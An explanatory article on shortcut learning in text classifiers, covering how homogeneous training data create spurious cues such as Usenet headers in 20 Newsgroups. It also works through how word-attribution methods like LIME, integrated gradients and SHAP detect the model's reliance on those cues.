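# Shortcut Learning in Text Classifiers: How Homogeneous Training Data Cause It and How Word Attribution Reveals It

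## Shortcuts, homogeneous data and why training finds them

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to learn a decision rule that works on the data at hand but fails when the data change slightly. In text classification, the rule often depends on something incidental to the task, such as an e-mail header, a stock phrase or one publisher's house style. A classifier that follows such a rule can score close to 100 per cent on new texts from the same source and still fail on texts from elsewhere. Models trained on narrow or uniform collections of texts are especially prone to the problem. Researchers often look for shortcuts with word attribution, a family of methods that score each word of an input by its influence on the model's output.

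### What a random split can and cannot test

A text classifier assigns a label to a text, such as spam or legitimate, toxic or harmless, positive or negative. Most classifiers compute a probability for each label, and the most probable label is the answer. The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A simple model has one weight for each word in its vocabulary, while a neural network may have hundreds of millions of weights.

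Training uses labelled examples to set the model's weights. A loss measures how badly the model did on each example. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, which is 0.01 for a probability of 99 per cent, 0.69 for 50 per cent and 4.6 for 1 per cent. An optimisation procedure called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this thousands of times.

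A model with enough weights could reach a low loss by memorising its training examples. To check for this, developers set aside a random part of the corpus before training and score the finished model on it. This is an in-distribution test, meaning that the held-out examples were collected in the same way as the training data. Besides accuracy, common scores include AUC and the false positive rate. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that the classifier marks as positive.

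A good in-distribution score shows that a model has done more than memorise, but not that it has avoided a shortcut. If a cue agrees with the label in 95 per cent of 10,000 texts, it will agree at the same rate in a random fifth of them, give or take about half a percentage point. A rule that uses only the cue will therefore score about 95 per cent on both that fifth and the remaining texts.

In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify those pictures by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three rules also fit a random held-out set, so accuracy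 on that set can't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to chance because the network had relied on position.

### A correlation in the data is not yet a shortcut

A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that works on the training data and its held-out test set but fails when the data change slightly. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in a dataset between a label and a feature that is not part of what the label means. Reliance is a trained model's actual dependence on a feature when it makes predictions. A spurious correlation leads to a shortcut when the model relies on the correlated feature.

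*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey by Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), identifies two origins of spurious correlations. World-induced correlations exist before anyone gathers data. If critics everywhere admire a certain director, the director's name will correlate with positive reviews even in a perfect sample, although a name expresses no opinion. Sampling-induced correlations come from how someone put the dataset together. Either kind can become a shortcut, but only if a model learns to rely on it.

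In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested how often models use the shortcuts available in MNLI, a corpus of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They searched the corpus for surface patterns that correlate with a label, then checked whether two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, depended on those patterns after training on MNLI. In the main test, counterfactual removal, a language model edited the pattern out of a text without changing its correct label, and the researchers measured the change in the classifier's prediction.

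Of ten strong patterns, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Three cues for contradiction changed BERT's predictions but had almost no effect on RoBERTa's, although both models had trained on the same data. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of the contradiction label by about ten, but neither model passed the test for relying on it. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured change is an upper bound on each pattern's own effect. The evidence that a model did not rely on a pattern is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did. Inspecting only the corpus would have overstated the number of shortcuts each model used.

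### Two ways for a corpus to be homogeneous

A dataset is homogeneous when the texts in the corpus, or in one of its classes, share a source, topic, format, author or generating procedure. It matters a good deal whether the whole corpus or only one class is uniform.

A company might train a classifier to separate complaints from compliments using 1,000 complaints from its helpdesk software, which opens every message with a line such as "Ticket 4471", and 1,000 compliments from a customer survey. Because each class has its own source, anything that marks the source predicts the label. The word "ticket" predicts it perfectly. The greeting, the length of the message and the use of full sentences predict it less reliably, but they remain if someone deletes the ticket line. A complaint that arrives through the survey will look like a compliment to a classifier that relies on these cues.

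A classifier can also learn a shortcut from a weaker form of this fault, in which every source supplies examples of both classes but in different proportions. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital's identity helped predict the diagnosis.

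The other kind of homogeneity leaves no such marks, because both classes share the same source and form. For example, a landlord might train a classifier to sort repair requests into urgent and routine, using only messages from a web form that asks tenants to name a single present fault: "Gas smell in the kitchen", "Loose handle on the bedroom door". The rule "urgent if the message mentions gas, fire or flooding" and the rule "urgent if someone is in danger now" agree on every message in the corpus. They disagree on a letter that reads "The gas smell has gone since your engineer came, thank you." The training data can't show which rule is right for that letter, because the form asked only about present faults. Deleting "gas" as a cue would not help, since the word does bear on urgency. The corpus lacks messages that mention gas when no one is in danger.

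*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows the same gap with an even smaller corpus. Its four training texts are "very good" and "not bad", both positive, and "very bad" and "not good", both negative. A model can fit them by learning how "not" changes the sentiment of an adjective, or by memorising the four word pairs. Both solutions classify every training text correctly, but they differ on "not very good", which is negative but contains the memorised positive pair "very good".

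Real corpora are far larger, but they leave similar gaps. There are so many possible texts that a sample will almost never contain two that differ by one word and have different labels. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, point out that without such pairs, a rule can fit the whole sample while ignoring small changes that alter the label. A learning procedure that favours simple rules will then tend to learn a rule of this kind.

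### Why training settles on the shortcut

Suppose the classifier trained on the complaints corpus is a logistic regression with one weight per word. Every weight starts at zero, so the classifier initially gives each message a 50 per cent chance of being a complaint. Gradient descent then changes each word's weight in proportion to a sum over the messages that contain the word, in which each complaint adds 0.5 and each compliment subtracts 0.5. "Ticket" occurs in all 1,000 complaints and no compliments, so its sum is 500. Suppose "refund", which is relevant to complaints, occurs in 120 complaints and 20 compliments. Its sum is 60 minus 10, or 50. After one step, the weight of "ticket" is therefore ten times the weight of "refund". As training continues, "ticket" alone becomes enough to separate the classes. The errors shrink towards zero, and so do the updates that would have raised the weight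 of "refund".

This calculation doesn't depend on what the words mean. The loss measures whether the answer was right, so a cue that yields the right answer lowers it as well as a reason would. Relying on a cue can even help on in-distribution data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), one of the few works to treat the matter exactly, proves that regression models face a trade-off between dependence on a spurious feature and test loss.

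*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) measured how much shortcuts harm text classifiers. It distinguishes three origins of a shortcut. The label may produce the cue, as when a crowdworker asked to write a contradiction uses "not". A hidden common cause may shape both the label and the cue. Or the collection procedure may favour texts in which cue and label agree. The researchers built each origin into three corpora (book reviews, news articles and film plots). They split the training texts into two groups in which the cue was useful to different degrees. In two of the three designs, it agreed with the label in 70 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of the other. They then reversed the cue at test time.

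They then compared ordinary training, which lowers the average loss over all the texts together, with invariant risk minimisation, which adds a penalty when the best classifier for one group is not also the best for the other. In all nine combinations, ordinary training did better on in-distribution data, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, and worse on the reversed texts, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The cue's strength varied between the groups, which could have exposed it, but pooling them discarded this evidence. A corpus from a single source, or one in which the cue is equally strong throughout, contains no such evidence.

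So far, models have relied on the shortcut because it was the better predictor within the corpus, but they can also rely on a shortcut that is the worse predictor. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated artificial datasets with a core feature that indicated the correct label 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut feature that was no more predictive, and usually less. They then made the shortcut feature more available by magnifying its share of the input. With enough magnification, networks relied on the shortcut feature even when it was less predictive.

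Some use of a correlated cue is rational, so Hermann and colleagues measured only the reliance beyond that of a statistically optimal classifier. They gave each trained network 900 artificial inputs that covered the combinations of the two features, calculated how much more closely its decisions tracked the shortcut than the core feature, and subtracted the same figure for the optimal classifier. Linear models showed little excess reliance. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more. These results match their mathematical analysis, which approximates a wide two-layer network. In that analysis, the nonlinear network always favours the more available of two equally predictive features, while the linear network has no such bias.

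These experiments used vectors of numbers and images, so they apply to text only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. One way to magnify a feature was to repeat it, and a template (a recurring surface form, such as a header or a stock phrase) may recur several times in one text. A feature was also more available when fewer nonlinear steps separated it from the input. Spotting the word "ticket" takes hardly any such steps, far fewer than working out whether a customer is being sarcastic.

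In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove how a network can come to rely on a shortcut instead of the true signal during training. They study a two-layer network learning exclusive-or, where the label depends on whether two binary inputs match and neither input alone is informative. The corpus of "very good" and "not bad" has this structure. A third input usually agrees with the label and serves as the shortcut. Early in training, the network's response to the shortcut grows exponentially. Most examples are soon classified correctly by a wide margin, so they contribute little to further learning, and the response to the true signal stays small.

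When exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, with their share shrinking towards zero as the inputs grow longer, the network's accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples that fit the shortcut and zero on the exceptions. This happens even with roughly as much data as would be enough to learn exclusive-or without the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that, when the share of exceptions is fixed, the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

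Training examples that contradict a shortcut raise the loss of a model that follows it, but an overparameterised model, which has more than enough capacity to fit every training example, can memorise these exceptions and still use the shortcut elsewhere. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that such models tend to do this. One of their tasks was to tell blonde from non-blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was correlated with gender. They gave the rare groups extra weight in training, a standard remedy. The smallest network misclassified 25.6 per cent of test pictures in its worst group. The largest networks, which made no training errors, misclassified more than 60 per cent in theirs, although their average accuracy over all pictures was better.

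Sagawa and colleagues explain the harm from model size by how much memorising each solution requires. If the core feature is noisy, a model that uses it must memorise many examples to fit all the training data, while a model that uses a clean shortcut need memorise only the exceptions. In their simulations, the harm from size disappeared once exceptions were as common as examples that followed the shortcut. Homogeneous data have the opposite effect, because more uniform classes contain fewer exceptions to memorise. The evidence comes from images and simulated data. Without the extra weighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so size worsens the problem but is not its root cause. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that classifiers avoid the problem if they model the texts of each class instead of what separates the classes, but this is disputed.

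### Should a single word ever predict the label?

Searching a corpus for possible shortcuts requires knowing which correlations count as spurious. Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task, all correlations between single words and labels are spurious. Even "amazing" should carry no information by itself about whether a film review is positive, because meaning depends on how words combine, and the word can appear under a negation, in a sarcastic remark or in a report of someone else's view. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally probable given any single feature, and they hold that a dataset meant to test understanding should have this property.

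Gardner and colleagues offer a simple model of why individual words come to predict labels in human-made datasets. The model assumes an ideal source in which a word occurs equally often with two labels. A person builds the dataset by drawing examples from this source, but when the word appears with the "wrong" label, they discard the example with probability r and draw again. Among the remaining texts that contain the word, the share with the favoured label is 1/(2 − r). This is one half when there is no bias (r = 0) and about 0.95 when r = 0.95. The share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same way does not reduce the bias, but only makes it easier to detect.

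Detection is a matter of comparing the observed share with the share expected under no bias. If a word occurs n times, a proportion p̂ of them with a given label, and p₀ is one divided by the number of labels, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

gives the gap in units of the variation that chance alone would produce. Take a word that occurs in 42 texts of a balanced two-class corpus, 40 of them in one class. Then p̂ is 40/42, or 0.952, and z = (0.952 − 0.5) / √(0.25/42) = 0.452/0.077, about 5.9. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large for any one word, but a vocabulary offers thousands of words and thousands of opportunities. Gardner and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For their 28,000 words and an overall error rate of 1 per cent, the threshold comes to about 5.0, and the word in the example would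 clear it.

The statistic depends on both how often a word occurs and how unevenly it is distributed across classes. A word that occurs twice, both times in the same class, scores only 1.4, while a word that occurs in 10,000 texts, 53 per cent of them in one class, scores 6.0, although hardly anyone would notice that imbalance by eye. In SNLI, an earlier corpus of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI, Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of words above the threshold, including function words such as "for" and "to".

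Gardner and colleagues also tested whether a trained model relied on these associations by giving it inputs of a single word. For each label, they compared the 50 words most associated with it by z against the 50 least associated. The model gave the label a higher average probability on the most associated words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural, and the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

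Some words, however, are legitimate evidence for a label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example "the pizza was amazing", in a corpus whose reviewers happen to like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers might well dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. Eisenstein also uses a small artificial grammar to show that words are uninformative about the label only if several probabilities balance exactly, including how often writers use negation in each class. Almost every word in almost every corpus will therefore correlate with some label, and identifying the correlations that could mislead requires knowledge of the task.

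Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, express the intuition as two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature did. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores low on both, and a good model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, so a model needs to take it into account but shouldn't predict the label from it alone. Joshi and colleagues found that erasing this kind of feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt the model's performance.

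Balancing the data until no correlation remains does not solve the problem either. Schwartz and Stanovsky's four texts are already balanced for single words, since each word occurs once with each label, yet a classifier that memorises word pairs from them is still misled. Pairs could be balanced too, then triples, but a classifier could learn nothing from a corpus balanced for every combination up to the length of its longest text.

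Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues grant that "amazing" is useful to anyone who only wants to sort film reviews; their standard is for datasets meant to measure understanding. For finding shortcuts, the statistic is best used to list possible ones. In the complaints corpus, "ticket" has a z of 31.6 and "refund" has a z of 8.5, both far above any reasonable threshold. Only someone who knows what a complaint is can tell that "ticket" is an accident of the helpdesk software and "refund" is not. Establishing which of these words the trained model relies on requires testing the model.

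## Newsgroup posts classified by their headers, and how word attribution works

Usenet was a network of discussion groups older than the web. Each post began with header lines that gave the sender, the subject and often the computer the post came from. 20 Newsgroups, a standard corpus for testing text classifiers, contains about 18,000 of these posts from 20 groups. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced a word-attribution method called LIME. They trained a classifier on two of the groups and used LIME to find that much of its excellent held-out score was due to the headers.

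### Atheism or Christianity

The classifier was a support vector machine, a model that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. It was trained to distinguish posts on atheism from posts on Christianity, using the words of each post but not their order. It labelled 94.0 per cent of held-out posts correctly. But when Ribeiro and colleagues computed word scores for an individual post, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either belief. "Posting" and "Host" match a header line, "NNTP-Posting-Host:", that names the sender's computer. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those posts were in the atheism class.

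The word "Posting" alone can't account for the classifier's 94 per cent accuracy. If the two classes were equally large, labelling posts that contain it as atheism and the rest as Christianity would be right about 72 per cent of the time. Some of the classifier's other cues were also accidents of the corpus. Ribeiro and colleagues report that even without the headers, the classifier picked out the names of people who posted often. The fault wasn't limited to support vector machines. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a random forest that reached 92.4 per cent on the same two classes by taking a vote among many decision trees, and it also gave weight to "Posting".

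To estimate how well the classifier would do outside the newsgroups, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject from a web directory and curated lists. The classifier labelled 57.3 per cent of them correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also trained a second classifier of the same type on posts from which they had removed by hand many of the words that would not generalise. It did worse than the first on held-out posts, at 88.6 per cent, but better on the web pages, at 69.0 per cent. Choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would therefore have meant picking the first, which generalised less well.

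However, cleaning recovered only 11.7 points, and the cleaned classifier still scored almost 20 points lower on the web pages than on the posts. Some shortcuts may have remained after cleaning, or the web pages may be written differently from arguments on Usenet. A test on one new source can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Scores without headers, signatures and quotations

The programming library scikit-learn distributes 20 Newsgroups with an option to strip headers, signatures and text quoted from other posts. Its documentation, *Real world datasets*, measures the effect of removing them on four groups (atheism, computer graphics, space and religion). It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which compares how often each word occurs in each class, and reports the F-score, where 1 is perfect. The F-score combines the share of posts assigned to a group that belong there with the share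 of the group's posts that the classifier finds.

| Training posts | Test posts | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| complete | complete | 0.882 |
| complete | stripped | 0.773 |
| stripped | stripped | 0.770 |

The documentation lists the cues that had inflated the score. Some header lines were more common in certain groups, as were senders with university addresses. The word "article" was informative because posters in some groups quoted each other more, and the software introduced each quotation with "In article", a reference number and the earlier writer's name. The names and e-mail addresses of individual posters were also cues. Testing only on posts later than the training posts did little to prevent the inflation, presumably because many of the same people were still posting.

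A sample post in scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* shows how such names get into the text. In it, Jon Livesey of the company SGI replies to Keith Schneider of Caltech, so the post contains both men's names and addresses before the argument begins. For a linear classifier trained on complete posts, the five most influential words for atheism were "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech". After stripping, "keith" and "caltech" dropped out of the list.

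The 0.11 fall in the F-score is only a rough measure of shortcuts, though, because stripping removes legitimate evidence along with the addresses. For example, the header of Livesey's post includes a subject line about morality and political atheists, and the passages he quotes are about morality too. Stripping also relies on simple heuristics that leave some metadata behind.

### Can people use the explanations?

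Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people examined many of a classifier's mistakes on 20 Newsgroups without noticing that it relied on a shortcut. The shortcut produces correct answers on this corpus, so examining mistakes is a poor way to find it. In their own experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues also gave people word scores.

In one experiment, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw six posts with explanations from the original and the cleaned classifier side by side, each explanation listing six words, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler procedure that deletes influential words one after another, and the posts were either random or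 chosen to cover the most influential words. The researchers tested each of the four combinations on 100 workers. Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four, and did best with LIME and the chosen posts.

In another experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten workers each looked at ten posts, each with ten scored words, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, once for each worker, and showed each of the ten resulting classifiers to five new workers. A third round, run the same way, produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose with each round, although the workers didn't know that the pages existed. Each path through the three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work and removed about 200 words when the researchers chose the posts for coverage. At least half the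 workers agreed on 174 of these words.

In a third experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with the influential parts of each picture marked. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

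The faults in all three tasks were easy to recognise once pointed out. Most people can see that "Host" has nothing to do with atheism, but shortcuts based on names are harder to spot. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) applied LIME to a classifier for posts on cryptography and electronics. For one post, the top words in every run were "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". The paper calls these words relevant to the content and says they make the model seem very credible. But Sternlight was the surname of a frequent poster in the cryptography group, and Netcom was an internet provider. The classifier was probably using these names as a shortcut, which expert readers mistook for sound reasoning even though LIME had listed the words.

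### Deleting a word

Attribution methods compute a word's score in different ways, which a small linear model can illustrate. Suppose the model's input for each word is 1 if the post contains the word and 0 if it does not. The weights are +2.0 for "Posting", +1.5 for "Host" and −1.0 for "God", and a positive total favours atheism. A post with all three words has a total of 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.5, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), converts to a 0.92 probability of atheism.

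The simplest method is to delete a word and run the model again. If f is the model's output and x is the text,

deletion score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Without "Posting", the total is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62, so the word's deletion score is 2.0 if f is the total and 0.30 if f is the probability. Deleting "God" raises the total to 3.5 and the probability to 0.97, so its scores are −1.0 and −0.05. "Posting" has twice the influence of "God" on the total but about six times its influence on the probability, because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 1. Even for a model this simple, a word score means little unless the output it refers to is specified.

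### Gradients and gradient times input

Deletion requires one run of the model per word, while a gradient scores every word at once. The gradient of f with respect to an input, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output would change if that input rose slightly. Gradient descent uses the same kind of calculation for weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the inputs vary.

In the linear model, the gradient of the total with respect to each input is the word's weight. The gradient of the probability p is the weight times p(1 − p), which for "Posting" is 2.0 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.14. That is less than half the 0.30 that deletion gives, and the gap widens as the model becomes more confident. At a probability of 0.999, the gradient would be 0.002. Ribeiro and colleagues mention this as a reason gradients are hard to interpret for confident predictions.

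A gradient describes sensitivity to an input, not how much the input contributed. A word that is absent from the post still has a gradient. Multiplying by the input's value corrects this:

gradient times input = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the total of the linear model, this gives 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0 for the three words present and 0 for every absent word.

Neural networks need one more step because they represent each word as an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Each number has its own gradient, and a method has to combine these gradients into one score for the word. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual ways to do this. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products, so the score can be positive or negative. Another option ignores the embedding's values, treats the gradients as a vector and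 takes its length, for instance the square root of the sum of their squares. A length is never negative, so it can show that the output is sensitive to a word but not which label the word favours.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient at a single point can miss an input's influence altogether. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

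Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the text x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the text and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0, at the baseline, to 1, at the text. In the linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so with a baseline of zeros the method returns the weights 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0. They add up to 2.5, the difference between the totals for the post and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for any model whose gradients are well behaved along the line. Software approximates the integral with an average over steps. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the correct value, and they recommend checking the sum.

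For text, they recommend a baseline in which every number in every embedding is 0. No real text has this form. They reason that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so an embedding of zeros is the extreme case of an unimportant word. Bastings and colleagues also list baselines built from the placeholder that a model uses for unknown or hidden words.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicted what kind of answer a question required. Most of the influential words were reasonable, such as "how many" for a numeric answer. But in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the word "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer.

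### LIME's local linear fit

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) does not need gradients, so it works for any classifier that a program can run. It fits a linear model that approximates the classifier near one text and uses the linear model's weights as word scores.

The procedure starts by making several thousand altered copies of the text, each with a random selection of its words deleted. The classifier then labels every copy. Write z for a copy, with zᵢ equal to 1 if word i is still there and 0 if it is gone. LIME fits a linear function

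g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

by choosing the values of φ that minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over the copies. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. D is a measure of distance between the two texts, and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a fixed number of words, such as six or ten, and fits φ for those alone.

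*A Survey of Explainable AI* interprets LIME's score of 0.15 for "Posting" to mean that removing the word would lower the probability of atheism from 0.58 to 0.43. This is at best a fair approximation, because the score summarises the effect of removing "Posting" from many copies of the text that have lost other words too. The score equals the effect of a single deletion if the classifier behaves linearly around the text. In that case the kernel width makes no difference either, and LIME recovers all three weights when applied to the total of the linear model.

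Because the copies are random, scores can vary between runs. There may also be no linear function that fits well, though a large error in the fit gives some warning of this.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. For attribution, the words are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Imagine adding the words of a text one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the output changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value of word i is the average change over all possible orders:

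φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)!/M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of words, and the sum runs over every set S of words other than i. v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i in a random order.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied Shapley values to machine learning under the name SHAP. They proved that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the model's output, apart from a constant. A missing feature scores zero. If a model changes so that a word adds at least as much as before to every set of other words, that word's score does not fall.

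Exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the words, and a text of 20 words has over a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee therefore derived a shortcut in the ordinary sense of the word, Kernel SHAP. It performs LIME's regression on a sample of the subsets but replaces π(z) with

(M − 1)/[C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where k is the number of words left in the copy and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. With this weighting and no penalty on the number of words, a regression over all the subsets gives exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty one, which means that the fit must be exact for both.

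In the linear model, including "Posting" adds 2.0 to the output whichever words are already present, so the Shapley values are again 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0 if an absent word has an input of 0. SHAP normally compares each input with its average over the data instead of with 0. For a linear model with independent inputs, a word's score is then its weight times the difference between its input and the average. If "Posting" occurs in 22 per cent of posts, its score is 2.0 × (1 − 0.22) = 1.56 in a post that contains it and 2.0 × (0 − 0.22) = −0.44 in a post without it. The missing header therefore counts as evidence for Christianity, which is a fair description of how such a model separates the classes.

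### When two header words are redundant

The methods agree on the linear model because each word's effect is independent of the others. Header words are seldom so convenient. "Posting" and "Host" come from the same line, and a model may need only one of them. Let a and b be the inputs for the two words, both equal to 1, and let the output be

f = min(1, a + b)

Either word is enough to bring the output to its maximum of 1.

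Deleting "Posting" leaves a + b = 1, so the output stays at 1 and the deletion score is 0. The same is true of "Host". The gradients are also 0, because a + b = 2 is well above the ceiling of 1 and a slight change to either input has no effect. Deleting both words drops the output to 0, so the model does use the header, but anyone relying on these scores would conclude that it doesn't.

Integrated gradients move both inputs from 0 to 1 together. Each gradient is 1 during the first half of the path, while a + b is below 1, and 0 during the second half, so each word receives the average, 0.5. Shapley values also give each word 0.5, because the word added first raises the output from 0 to 1, the other adds nothing, and each word comes first in half the orders.

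LIME's word scores depend on the kernel width. This two-word text has four possible copies. The output is 0 for the empty copy and 1 for the other three. If all four count equally, the best linear fit gives each word 0.5. If the one-word copies instead count half as much as the full text and the empty copy counts one hundredth as much, each word gets about 0.03, because the fit then depends almost entirely on copies with an output of 1.

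A similar-looking model, the product a × b, shows that a score of 0.5 does not fully describe how a model uses a word. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use this product as an example of methods disagreeing without any of them being wrong. Both words are necessary, since deleting either one brings the output to 0. The table gives the score of one word under each method. "Posting" stands for the linear model, and LIME uses the two weightings just described.

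| Method | Linear model (total) | Either word is enough: min(1, a + b) | Both words are necessary: a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value, absent = 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, equal weights | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, weights concentrated near the text | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

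Integrated gradients and Shapley values credit both words, but they give the same scores to two models that would respond differently to an edit. Removing "Posting" from every post would disable the shortcut in the product model but have no effect on the model in which either word is enough. Deleting one word at a time distinguishes the two models but misses the redundant cue. Deleting suspected words together, as well as singly, covers both cases, provided someone already suspects the right group of words. Ribeiro and colleagues found the weakness of single deletions in practice when they trained classifiers that used at most ten known words per text and checked how many of these each method recovered. LIME recovered over 90 per cent. Removing one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where changing one word often left the prediction unchanged.

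The agreement between integrated gradients and Shapley values in the table also depends on the example. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because it is always the smaller input on the straight line from the baseline, so only x₁ affects the output. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from 0 to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

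Changing the baseline can also change the attributions, even when the model and text stay the same. For the product a × b, Sarpong and Commey calculate that integrated gradients give each word 0.5 from a baseline of (0, 0), but give 0 to "a" and 1 to "b" from a baseline of (1, 0). Only "b" differs from the second baseline, so it receives all the credit.

When word attribution is used to detect reliance, the most important choice may be how to treat the other words when one is absent. Suppose a model's total is 2.0 for posts that contain "Posting" and 0 for all others, and "Host" occurs in exactly the same posts, 22 per cent of the corpus. The model does not use "Host". If Shapley values are computed as though the two words were independent, "Host" scores 0. But Lundberg and Lee define SHAP through the average output over posts that share the known words. Knowing that a post contains "Host"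 then implies that it contains "Posting", so "Host" alone raises the expected total from 0.44 to 2.0. The two words split the gain of 1.56, and "Host" gets 0.78 although its weight is 0. This score reflects how informative "Host" is in the corpus, but it is misleading as a measure of the model's reliance on the word. In practice, Lundberg and Lee's approximations assume independence, which avoids this problem but requires the model's output for posts with "Host" and no "Posting", a kind of text it was not trained on.

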